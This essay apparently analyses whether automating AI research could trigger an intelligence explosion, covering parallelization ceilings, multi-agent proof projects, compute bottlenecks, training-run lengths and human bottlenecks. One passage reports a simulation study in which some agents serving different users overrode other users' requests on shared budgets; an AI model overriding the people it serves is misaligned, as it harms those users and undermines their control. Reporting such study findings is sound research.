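More researchers speed up progress only if the lab can divide the research into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. A second identical factory can double the number of cars a company makes, but a second research team that does exactly what the first one does only repeats its discoveries, which adds almost nothing. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, starts from this difference between goods and ideas in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026).

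The Jones equation represents all of this with a single exponent, λ. Human teams also lose effort to duplication, but a million copies of one model could lose far more, because copies with the same weights and instructions tend to have the same ideas.

### Many attempts at one problem

Some duplication is worth paying for. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a study for the research organization RAND on how the US Air Force should develop new technology, Nelson (1959) argued that running several competing projects may be most efficient in the early, cheaper stages, especially when the advance sought is large. Nobody knows at that point which approach will work, so the extra projects insure against choosing one that fails.

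The benefit of running many copies of a model on the same problems depends on how much their failures overlap. Suppose a model solves 10% of the problems in a set. If each copy has an independent 10% chance of solving each problem, 50 copies will together solve about 99.5% of them. But if every copy solves the same 10%, 50 copies will still solve only 10%.

Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. Copies of one model are probably closer to the second than a human team is, because people have different teachers and habits. According to *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on the AI research blog Interconnects, similar models draw on the same range of solutions, so the gain from adding agents soon levels off. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

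Even useful differences between attempts help only if somebody can combine the results. Naskręcki, in *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, gave a language model the same problem eleven times. The solution was a chain of seven steps, each needing a different insight. Only one attempt reached the right answer, but together the eleven covered most of the solution. A team that pooled its partial results could have saved a lot of that work, if it could tell which parts were right.

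Today's agents are not very good at pooling what they know. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they treat one another as tools, with clear requests and results, but struggle when they have to deal with one another as long-lived peers without a clear hierarchy. *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸 2026), a Chinese account of the same experiments, describes one in which the researchers split the key facts of a decision among several agents. The groups chose the best option at most about 85% of the time, less often than a single agent with all the facts.

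Coordination did help in a search for security flaws. Anthropic set 45 agents to work on 15 open-source programs, each on its own virtual machine, with a shared forum where they could discuss and check findings. They found 266 flaws using about 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using about 6.5 million. However, about half of the coordinated team's flaws were outside the core directories that the separate agents were told to search. Within those directories, both methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The forum apparently let the team find more places where an extra agent was useful, without making each agent much more productive.

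### Steps that have to wait

Some tasks can't start until others finish. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design that *Lossy self-improvement* applies to AI research, gives the effect of this on a single project. If a share *p* of the work can be divided among *n* workers and the rest has to go in sequence:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/n)

When 90% of a project can be divided, ten workers finish it 5.3 times as fast as one, a thousand finish it 9.9 times as fast, and a million finish it 10 times as fast.

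Moonshot AI says its *Agent Swarm*, which coordinates up to 300 agents, completes tasks about 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. If a typical task used all 300, Amdahl's law would imply that about 22% of the work can't be divided among agents, and a million agents would be barely faster than 300. Many tasks probably use fewer, so the true limit on the speedup may be higher.

The other is FormaTheoria, which researchers at Tsinghua University and the University of Warwick developed to check mathematical proofs by computer. 韩 (2026) reports in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that working in parallel made it 4.2 times as fast. One of its proofs contains 30,298 statements, and the longest chain in which each statement depends on the one before has 458 links. If every statement took equally long and had to wait for those it depends on, an unlimited number of agents could finish at most about 66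 times (30,298 ÷ 458) as fast as one.

Amdahl's law assumes a project of fixed size, whereas a lab with a million copies would also start more projects. This helps as long as the lab has enough good ones. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) judges that most economically relevant tasks can be split into parts that need little shared context, but calls the exact share an open problem. However, most improvements in AI research must eventually go into the same model, where they can interfere with one another.

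### Trammell's ceiling

The usual growth models account for duplicated work with an exponent, λ, that stays the same however many researchers there are. If λ is 0.5, a million copies make progress a thousand times as fast as one copy, and a trillion make it a million times as fast. In these models, a lab could reach any speed by adding enough researchers.

Trammell finds this implausible. He imagines a robot factory where engineers are trying to produce each robot more cheaply or quickly. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, but somebody would have to build it first.

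He calls aids of this kind parallelization technology. The term covers whatever researchers need to divide their work, do it simultaneously and put it back together, including the software that runs teams of AI agents. In his model, the scarcer of two things limits research: the researchers themselves or the technology for using them together. If *L* is the research labor a lab has and *P* is the most it can use at once, then:

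usable research labor = min(L, P)

A lab that can organize only 10,000 copies gains nothing by running a million until it finds a way to raise *P*.

The effect on the feedback loop depends on how fast *P* rises as software improves. Trammell considers three cases. If *P* keeps up with the number of copies, the loop behaves as in the standard model. If *P* rises more slowly but still outpaces the growing difficulty of research, progress accelerates less sharply. If *P* rises only fast enough to offset that difficulty, automation may raise the growth rate once, but the rate doesn't keep rising.

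We can quantify these cases with the Jones equation and the earlier example of an accelerating lab, where λ is 0.8, β is 0.6 and the first doubling takes six months. Each doubling of efficiency gives this lab twice as many copies, but it needs only 1.68 times as much usable labor to keep its pace. In every row of the table except the first, *P* is already the scarcer of the two.

| Rise in usable labor with each doubling of efficiency | Result | 10th doubling (months) | All ten (months) |
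|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Accelerates as in the standard model | 1.7 | 35 |
| 1.8 times | Accelerates more slowly | 3.7 | 48 |
| 1.68 times | Steady growth | 6.0 | 60 |
| 1.5 times | Slows down | 13.7 | 94 |

The last row goes beyond Trammell's three cases. There progress slows even though *r*, at 1.33, is comfortably above 1.

This means we can conclude less from past estimates of *r*. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than the difficulty of having many work at once. If so, labs have rarely reached the ceiling, and we can learn little from history about how fast it rises. An *r* below 1 would still rule out an explosion with fixed inputs, but an *r* above 1 would no longer be enough to produce one.

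A strict ceiling is a simplification, since additional copies probably become less useful gradually, not all at once. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a more gradual limit, in which an AI workforce takes on the most divisible tasks first, so λ falls as the workforce grows. For example, if λ is 0.8 for the first thousand copies and 0.4 from there to a million, the million copies make progress about 4,000 times as fast as one copy. If λ stayed at 0.8, they would make progress about 63,000 times as fast.

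Copies could also research how to raise the ceiling, which would make *P* part of the loop. Trammell expects this research to face the same constraints as any other. He says that economists have barely studied how quickly the ceiling can rise, and his model does not estimate it.

### Speed and ability

The futurist Ramez Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) that adding more AI agents mainly increases speed, because they can solve many problems sooner. They add much less to what he calls intelligence, the ability to solve harder problems. He thinks the evidence already suggests that gains on those problems often shrink very quickly as agents are added, and may stop altogether.

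He compares the gains that experiments have measured with those assumed in studies that predict an intelligence explosion. He scales each curve so that the gain from going from one agent to ten equals one unit. The measured curves are already far below the assumed ones at 100 agents. Extended to a billion agents, they are lower by orders of magnitude.

That extension covers a ten-million-fold increase in the number of agents, which is a large extrapolation from data that Naam admits is more limited than he would like. Curves of this kind also depend on what the experiments measure. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's Claude Research system, in which a lead agent gives subtasks to others, beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test while using 3.75 times as many tokens. No team could keep improving at that rate on a fixed test, because it would soon run out of problems to solve. A curve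 may therefore flatten because the test is too small rather than because the extra agents are useless.

Naam also points out that token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold. If poor division of labor explained the whole gap, doubling the tokens would add 7% to output. But the gap is better evidence that something limits research than that copies interfere with one another, because experiments need chips as well as ideas, and researchers use agents for much more than running experiments.

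The distinction between speed and ability matters less for the feedback loop than Naam suggests. A lab has thousands of problems that its models can already solve, and a larger research workforce would solve them sooner. His argument is much stronger for the rare conceptual breakthroughs that may be needed once those problems run out. He considers it an open question whether teams of agents can produce such breakthroughs, and says that copies of today's models could do so repeatedly only with major advances in how well agents divide up problems.

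One result from 2026 counts against him. Noah Smith, who republished the essay on his blog, says in his introduction that many people credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to a VentureBeat headline he links to, the swarm had 10,000 agents. The problem is hard, but without a comparison with a smaller swarm of, say, 100 agents, we can't tell how much the additional agents contributed.

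### A thousand agents on one proof

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive integers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. In September 2026, Anthropic released a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Dozens of agents and one researcher had produced it in 11 days.

Their early attempts failed. Anthropic says that the agents soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively, and that this work supplied only about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate code. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) reports that the agents also duplicated one another's work. The platform that solved the problem, also called Prove2Me, comes from a group at Columbia University. It breaks a theorem into small statements and records which depend on which, so an agent can look up what is ready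 to work on. The finished proof used 29,511 of these smaller theorems, by Anthropic's count. The researcher stepped in only occasionally, for example to tell the agents which part to finish soon.

Two months later, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) described a second run with 1,000 agents and a newer model. This time the agents worked without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. One agent led 999 helpers, and the team used an ordinary shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. They completed the proof in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast as the first team.

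Only part of that gain came from having more agents. The second team needed a third as many output tokens, about 2 billion instead of 6 billion, which accounts for a factor of three. The other factor of three came from producing tokens faster, with at least ten times as many agents writing only about three times as many tokens an hour. Each agent averaged about 19 tokens a second, perhaps because it spent much of its time waiting for Lean to check its work or for other agents to finish.

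The second team also had a head start. Anthropic gave it the 60 main statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the proof route, and 47 lemmas that the first team had proved. We therefore can't separate the effect of team size from the effects of the better model and the easier starting point.

The two runs are better evidence that the ceiling can move. When Anthropic ran 100 agents on a single shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Giving each agent its own small virtual machine removed that limit. The newer model also managed with general-purpose tools, whereas the older one had needed a specialized platform. In 2025, when developers usually wrote out each agent's role by hand, Anson Ho and Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI predicted that labs would train models to coordinate instead. If better models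 also coordinate better, *P* rises along with the quality of the software, which is necessary for the loop to keep accelerating.

### Why proofs are a favorable case

Work of this kind suits a large team unusually well. Lean accepts or rejects each piece, so one agent's mistake doesn't spread unnoticed to the others. Agents can also work out of order, because once the team has agreed on the exact wording of a lemma, one agent can use it in a later proof while another is still proving it. This means that long chains of dependent statements, like the 458-link chain in FormaTheoria's proof, cause much less delay. In an experiment, by contrast, nobody can use a result before it comes in.

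The agents were also following a known route. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who had £1 million over five years to formalize a proof of the theorem, ran Anthropic's version through an independent check and confirmed that it works. He writes in *FLT* (2026), on his blog Xena, that the proof faithfully follows the early literature and adds nothing to it mathematically. For Buzzard, the achievement is that a swarm of agents could translate thousands of pages in 11 days.

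A larger project in October required more than translation. Axiom Math, an AI company, formalized the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians had written the original proof in about 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and together they produced 43.1 million lines of Lean.

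The agents started from a plan, the "blueprint" that Cureton, Ilin and colleagues published with *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. The project had 108 milestones and about 380 small tasks, according to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026). The team found 34 places where it had to depart significantly from the published record. The most serious departure corrected a false claim in a 1986 proof, which required a new result in group theory and help from two experts in the field. Agents that work through established material can therefore find new problems and help to solve them.

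AI research has some work like this, such as making a program run faster without changing its output, but choosing what to research has no blueprint and no quick check. *Lossy self-improvement* argues that many researchers can use three or four agents at once, but few could think up 300 to 400 tasks for them every day. A lead agent with 999 helpers would face the same problem on a larger scale. If each helper needed a new task every hour, the lead would have to assign one every 3.6 seconds. The Fermat team avoided some of this work by letting helpers claim tasks from the database, but somebody still has to add worthwhile tasks to it.

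### What copies have that human teams lack

Copies have advantages over people in a large organization. A new copy can start with the same information as the rest of the team and can read all of its code and experiment records. Trammell thinks switching from people to AI could therefore cause a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together. Adding copies also needn't lower the team's quality, whereas a lab that keeps hiring people eventually has to take less talented ones.

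Copies presumably won't leave to start a competing company. Trammell notes that in some economic growth models this would help technological progress a great deal, because a lab could invest in research without worrying that its staff would take the results elsewhere.

Copies also have no careers to protect, but they may still work at cross purposes if they serve different people. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, simulated groups of users who shared something such as a compute budget or a food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. Some agents overrode other users' requests, and some stalled as teams grew. When agents shared a budget, naming a leader and stating the priorities clearly helped. A lab whose researchers each run their own agents on shared chips could have the same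 trouble, though a fully automated lab with a single set of goals should have less.

AI copies' lack of diversity is currently a weakness, but Trammell expects diversity to become a strength. Neural networks are far easier to change than brains, so labs could train copies to have different knowledge and habits of thought, or let them diverge by learning from different work. In time, a team of copies might be more varied than a human team of the same size. Making copies differ would take extra compute and lose some of the advantage of starting out alike, because copies that know different things have more to explain to one another.

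### How to measure the ceiling

Trammell proposes an experiment to replace some of this guesswork. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small open-source language model, more efficient to train. After a fixed period, they would compare the groups' progress and look for the size at which additional agents mostly duplicate work or get in each other's way. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how much investment in those tools can raise that size.

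This design would avoid the main weakness of the historical estimates, which can't separate λ from β because effort and efficiency rose together. The groups all start from the same software, so over a short enough period they face the same difficulty and differ only in size. If 100 agents make progress five times as fast as ten, λ is about 0.7 in that range. If 10,000 agents are only 1.2 times as fast as 1,000, λ has dropped to 0.08 and the group is close to its maximum speed.

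The result would still somewhat overstate how useful large teams are for frontier research. NanoGPT is small and success is measured by a single score, so agents can test many ideas separately and quickly see which ones work. A change to a frontier model has to improve many abilities without damaging others, and its benefit may appear only in a much larger training run.

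## Experiments: the compute and the time they take

Large training runs use the same chips that run the copies. Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips and needs 1,000 of them for a week to test one idea. If it runs copies on half of its chips, it can test 50 ideas a week on the other half. If it runs copies on 90,000 chips, it has almost twice as many researchers, but they can test only 10 ideas a week. Human researchers don't create this conflict because they don't run on the lab's chips.

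Experiments were the main use of research compute even before copies could do much of the work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that only 9.6% of this spending was for the final training runs of released models. The rest went mostly to experiments, along with generating training data and training unreleased models. The share for final runs was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies.

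These figures are shares of spending, and experiments probably account for a smaller share of the actual computation, because chips sit idle between runs and some jobs fail. Still, labs chose to spend billions of dollars on testing ideas when they could have hired more people. If a lab moved most of this compute to running copies of AI researchers, its much larger workforce would have far fewer experimental results to work with.

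### Substitutes and complements

How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how strongly a firm changes its mix of two inputs when their relative price changes. Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. If σ is 1, a lab will use twice as much compute per researcher as before. If σ is 2, it will use four times as much, and if σ is 0.5, only 1.41 times as much. If σ is 0, the mix doesn't change, just as a car needs one steering wheel whatever the price.

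Inputs with σ above 1 are substitutes, and inputs with σ below 1 are complements. A standard formula combines experiment compute, *E*, and research labor, *L*, into research effort, *F*:

F = (γE^ρ + (1−γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

γ is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes E^γ · L^(1−γ). The table shows how research effort changes as the lab adds labor, with compute fixed and both inputs weighted equally.

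| σ | Effort with 100 times the labor | Effort with a million times the labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | 250,000 times | none |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times | none |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 24 times | 32 times |
| 0.71 | 3.9 times | 5.6 times | 5.7 times |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times | 2 times |

When the inputs are complements, even an unlimited number of copies can't push research effort past the ceiling. Critics of a software explosion have applied to AI research a σ of about 0.7, which is one estimate for labor and capital in US manufacturing. At that value, AI software could never improve more than about six times as fast as today without more chips. But the result is sensitive to σ. At 0.83, the ceiling is 32 times today's pace, and a lab with a hundred times the labor gets more than half the gain it would get at σ = 1.

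### Two answers from four labs

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what σ implies for a lab that has automated its research and gets no new chips. They combined the formula for research effort with the Jones equation. In terms of λ (parallel returns) and β (rising difficulty), growth becomes explosive under these conditions:

| Elasticity | Condition for explosive growth |
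|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ > β |
| σ equal to 1 | (1−γ)λ > β |
| σ below 1 | β < 0 |

The first condition is the familiar *r* above 1. The second multiplies λ by labor's weight, as Davidson and Houlden do. The third is much harder to meet because it requires a negative β, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier to find. Progress would then accelerate even in a lab with a fixed human staff, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

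They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each lab they collected the number of employees, average pay, the rental price of chips and the compute used for training. By definition, σ is above 1 if a lab's compute per employee rises by a larger percentage than the ratio of wages to the price of compute.

In their first version, research effort depends on labor and the raw amount of research compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages during the period, and the labs bought so much more of it that compute's share of spending rose. The estimate of σ is 2.58, so if the relative price of labor doubles, a lab uses about six times as much compute per employee. At that value, copies of AI researchers could largely make up for a shortage of chips.

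In the second version, research depends on the number of experiments a lab can run near the size of its largest models. These experiments became more expensive because the models grew faster than compute got cheaper. The labs paid the higher price rather than replacing the experiments with more staff. This time the estimate of σ is −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean the inputs can't replace each other at all.

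Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that every lab used one-third as much compute for research as for training in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. An error in this ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but it may not have. The assumption also keeps the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run constant, although the second estimate is supposed to show how that number responds to prices. If only final runs count as training, Denain and Wu's figures imply that OpenAI spent nine times as much on other research compute as on training.

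The one reason to prefer the second version is that taking the size of training runs into account moved σ from 2.58 to about zero, which shouldn't happen if only raw compute mattered. This is weak evidence, because it comes from only four companies and much of the data is guesswork. Cunningham and colleagues ask labs to publish how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems, which would remove the largest guess.

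*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes further and leaves research labor out of the equation:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

In the forecast, only experiment compute moves research forward, so a million copies of an AI researcher would add nothing. This assumption is there partly to simplify the model, and it is best treated as an extreme case, because labs would hardly compete for researchers who made no difference.

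### When experiments grow with the model

Better algorithms increase the number of AI researchers and could also relieve the shortage of compute. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many test models of a given ability. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) points out that this undermines the objection, which assumes one of the two inputs stays fixed.

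The algebra supports this. If both inputs rise in proportion to *A*, so does research effort, whatever the value of σ:

F(A·E, A·L) = A · F(E, L)

Putting this into the Jones equation gives a growth rate that rises with A^(λ−β), so the condition is again λ > β. Complementarity between copies and experiments doesn't change it as long as both grow together. That requires each improvement to help experiments as much as it helps copies, and nobody knows whether it would.

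In Whitfill and Wu's second version, better algorithms don't add experiments. The number of near-frontier experiments is:

experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute

The factor *x* is the gain from testing ideas on smaller models. If a lab can reliably predict results from tests a thousandth the size of its largest training run, *x* is 1,000. If efficiency then doubles, the lab's research compute is worth twice as much, but so is the compute in its largest training run, because the lab uses the improvement to train a better model. A test at 1% of that size still takes up the same number of chips for the same time, so the efficiency gain cancels out and the lab can't run any more of these tests than before.

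Since each copy now needs less compute, the lab could move chips from copies to experiments. But if copies used 20% of the research chips to begin with and experiments used the rest, this could increase the number of experiments by at most 25%, however efficient the copies became.

The lab could also train smaller models. If the final run used a tenth of the compute, the lab could run ten times as many tests near that size. At the recent rate of progress, with training efficiency tripling every year, it would give up about two years of software gains. That is a large loss today, but it would be worthwhile for a lab that could then make those gains in a few months.

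The remaining option is to learn more from small experiments. A fixed value of *x*, however large, doesn't change the condition for an explosion, because it multiplies the number of experiments only once. To change that condition, the copies would have to keep finding ways to predict the results of large runs from ever smaller ones.

Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed on whether results from small models carry over to larger ones. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and more research could improve these methods. But some techniques don't work at all on small models. An AI researcher interviewed by Forethought gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. It works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. A lab that tested it only on GPT-1 and GPT-2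 might have abandoned it.

Forethought has a good argument against the strictest version of this limit. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than before. If the number of these experiments were a hard limit on algorithmic progress, progress should have slowed, but it didn't. However, the number of researchers also grew a great deal, which may have made up for the loss. The history is therefore strong evidence against a σ of zero but only weak evidence against one slightly below 1.

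### How much better thinking could help

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. In March 2024, they considered the same 900-fold increase in labor as in Davidson and Houlden's scenario (30 copies per employee, each 30 times as fast). Most of the interviewees named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint, and one said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute. They guessed that overall progress would be two to 20 times as fast.

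If we treat all 900-fold as extra labor, each doubling of labor would make research between 7% and 36% faster. With σ at 1, this puts (1−γ)λ between 0.10 and 0.44, and β would have to be lower than (1−γ)λ for progress to accelerate with fixed compute. The earlier examples of the accelerating and slowing labs both used much higher values of β than that. The interviewees were also considering an easier case, in which their company's compute kept growing as usual and it had extra chips to run the copies. But their guesses covered only the first jump in labor, and five people found through Forethought's professional contacts are a small and selective sample.

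The researchers disagreed most about how much the copies could save by choosing and designing experiments better. Copies could watch every run and stop the unpromising ones early. They could also catch mistakes in reasoning, such as building a well-programmed experiment to answer the wrong question. One researcher thought a few experiments produce most of the value, so copies might learn to run more of the best ones. Another replied that people are already good at choosing experiments and that noisy results limit how much better anyone can get.

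Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems were better than human experts, in some situations, at predicting which research ideas would succeed. Such predictions could help a lab choose experiments, but the gain is limited. If one experiment in ten now leads to an improvement, choosing perfectly would produce ten times as many improvements from the same compute. After that, the lab could go faster only by getting more compute or running experiments that use less of it, and each further improvement would probably take more tests to find.

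Some research needs few chips. Small experiments often take longer to program than to run, so fast copies could do many more of them. One interviewee said that a shortage of talent, rather than compute, holds back fine-tuning. Copies could also improve the software around a model, such as its tools and instructions. Forethought argues that a lab can improve its AI as long as compute doesn't limit every way of doing so. This is a fair criticism of applying a single σ to all research, although a method that needs little compute today may stop producing improvements sooner than methods that need more.

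A thought experiment starts by reducing research labor instead of increasing it. A normal lab has 4,000 researchers, 10 million H100 chips and a year to work. A slow lab has the same total compute, but only 800 researchers of average ability and one week to use 500 million chips. Most people would expect the slow lab to achieve far less. That suggests labor matters a great deal even when compute is the same, so a third lab with 200,000 excellent copies, thinking 50 times as fast as people, should achieve far more than the normal one.

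But losing labor can slow research much more than adding labor speeds it up. With σ at 0.5 in the earlier formula, a lab with a hundredth of the labor does research about 50 times as slowly, while one with a hundred times the labor is only twice as fast. The slow lab also has the practical problems of managing 625,000 chips per researcher and doing training runs that, at their largest, would normally take months. If AI research had always worked under these conditions, people would have developed methods to suit them, and the slow lab would do better. The comparison is a good reason to doubt that extra labor is useless, but we can't use it to work out how much faster the third lab would be.

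Forethought thinks σ for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1. It notes that most economic estimates come from cases where the ratio of labor to capital changed only about twofold, and that these estimates count more workers but not smarter or faster ones. It also thinks a ceiling below ten times today's speed is implausible. It tentatively estimates a 10–40% chance that software gains alone could multiply effective training compute by at least 100,000 in less than a year, despite limited compute.

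The case for a high ceiling rests mostly on judgment about what superhuman researchers could do with today's chips. The interviewees' lower guesses would fit a ceiling below ten. On the present evidence, a large initial speed-up looks likely, but it is much less clear that the copies could keep accelerating after using up the easy savings in compute.

### Waiting for a training run

Even a lab with plenty of chips has to wait for its training runs to finish. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's final run took between 90 and 165 days. It also reports that training times for frontier language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and it expects them to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027.

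The limit comes from the cost of starting too early. Suppose a lab wants to finish a model by a certain date and has to fix its methods and chips when the run begins. Starting earlier gives it more training time, but starting later gives it better software and hardware. If these improve at a combined continuous rate *g* per year and the run lasts *T* years, the result is proportional to:

T · e^(−gT)

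This is largest when *T* is 1/*g*. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and hardware 1.35 times as good for its price. Together these give a 4.05-fold improvement per year, or a continuous rate *g* of 1.40, so the longest sensible run is 0.71 years, or about 8.6 months.

The same formula suggests that labs would shorten their training runs if research sped up. If software improved ten times as fast, the best length would fall to about a month, because training methods would be badly outdated within weeks. On the same chips, a one-month run uses about an eighth of the compute of an 8.6-month run, so part of the improvement in software would only make up for the shorter training.

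Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates how much retraining slows the acceleration. It assumes that software efficiency has to double about five times before research goes twice as fast, as it does in the accelerating lab. For the whole cycle to go twice as fast, the lab must also train each new model in half the time. It can do that with a sixth doubling, which lets it train an equally capable model with half the compute. Progress still accelerates, but doubling its pace takes six doublings of efficiency instead of five. For the accelerating lab, the formula then reaches infinity at about 55 months instead of 46.

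The delay is much longer if automation arrives suddenly, before labs have shortened their training runs. In one of Forethought's examples, software already doubles in efficiency about once a month when AI copies take over the research. The formula then reaches infinity in five months without retraining, ten months if the first training run lasts 30 days, and 16 months if it lasts 100 days. Forethought concludes that an explosion in less than ten months is unlikely unless training runs have already become much shorter or the lab can improve its models a lot without retraining them.

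### Why a shortest turn rules out infinity

All these models let training runs shrink indefinitely. Ord asks what happens if they can't. He defines generation time as the time one turn of the feedback loop takes, from one improvement to the next that builds on it. A turn might include finding a better training method, using it to train a new AI model, and putting that model to work on the next method.

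For example, suppose the research capacity of a lab's AI systems is *A*, which starts at 1. In the usual continuous model, capacity might grow at the rate:

dA/dt = A²

If time is in months, *A* reaches infinity after exactly one month. Now suppose that a turn takes a month and adds A² to the lab's capacity all at once, when the new model is ready:

| Months | Research capacity, *A* |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
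| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 42 |
| 4 | 1,806 |
| 5 | 3,263,442 |

This is faster than any exponential, but *A* is finite on every date. Each turn takes at least a month, so the lab has completed only a finite number of them by then, and each has added a finite amount. More copies can increase the gain from a turn, but they can't shorten it to less than a month. Staggering several training runs doesn't help either, because a discovery still has to go through a full turn before it improves the copies that make the next discovery.

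Ord's theorem gives the exact condition. Let Tₙ be the length of the *n*th turn and ΔAₙ the amount that turn adds to *A*. Then *A* reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if:

ΣTₙ converges and ΣΔAₙ diverges to +∞

To reach an infinite total by a given date, the lengths of all the turns must add up to a finite time, and the gains from them must add up to more than any finite amount. Otherwise, either only finitely many turns fit before the date, which can't produce an infinite total, or the total gain has a limit that even infinitely many turns can't exceed.

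However much each turn adds, *A* can reach infinity by a finite date only if the turns shorten fast enough. If the *n*th turn takes 1/*n* months, the total time has no limit, so *A* doesn't reach infinity by any date. If it takes 1/*n*^1.01 months, the total time is finite, and *A* reaches infinity even with gains of only 1/*n* per turn. Solomonoff's doublings reach infinity in Ord's simplified version because each takes half as long as the one before.

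*A*'s doubling time can be misleading here. In the fifth month of the table, capacity doubles almost eleven times, or about once every three days on average, although each turn still takes a month. Someone who tracked only doubling times might think the lab's capacity was heading toward infinity. Ord suggests that governments could require labs to report their generation times, especially for the main phase of training and for later reinforcement learning.

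A minimum turn length may make little difference at first. Suppose each turn doubles efficiency at the accelerating lab, but no turn can take less than three months. The lab reaches its thousandfold gain after about 38 months instead of 35. After 46 months, when the original formula gives infinite efficiency, its software is about 6,000 times as efficient as at the start. From then on, efficiency grows at a steady rate of 16-fold a year. Ord thinks it quite plausible that progress will speed up as turns get shorter, then continue at a steady growth rate until it nears some limit on AI's abilities.

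How short a turn of the loop can get depends on what the lab is improving. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, while an agent can rewrite its own instructions in seconds. Chan and colleagues mention that a lab could repeatedly improve the same model through post-training, the refinements that come after the main training phase, instead of starting from scratch each time. They say it is unclear how far this can go. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon if the underlying model stays the same.

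A lab that still needed three months per turn could complete only four turns a year. To fit ten years of software progress at today's rate into one year, it would need each turn to deliver two and a half years' worth, or about a 16-fold gain in efficiency.

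## The research work still done by people

A copy of an AI researcher adds to the research workforce only on tasks it can do. If people have to do the rest, even a lab with plenty of chips and very short training runs must wait for those people to finish their work.

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks. Nine go to programming, running experiments and writing up, and one goes to choosing the idea and deciding whether to trust the results. If AI copies do the nine weeks' work instantly, the project still takes one week of the researcher's time. She can then finish ten projects in the time one used to take, but adding more copies won't raise that number.

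Amdahl's law applies here too, with human work in place of the sequential steps. The table shows how much faster research becomes.

| Share of the work that AI does | AI is ten times as fast as people | AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

When AI does a quarter of the work, the speed of the copies has little effect on how fast research goes. The larger gains also depend on people being able to move all their time to the remaining tasks. A programmer whose work the copies take over would have to become good at choosing research ideas, and the lab would need ten times as many ideas worth testing.

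### How the human share affects the loop

The work left to people weakens the feedback loop more than the tenfold limit suggests. Suppose that in the accelerating lab from the earlier example, where λ is 0.8 and β is 0.6, copies do nine tenths of the work, start out as fast as people, and get faster in proportion to the efficiency of the lab's software. As the copies speed up, their tasks take up less of each project's time, so the next speed-up saves less. If we measure research effort by projects finished per month, progress accelerates only while the copies' share of project time, multiplied by λ, is greater than β, which for this lab means a share above 75%.

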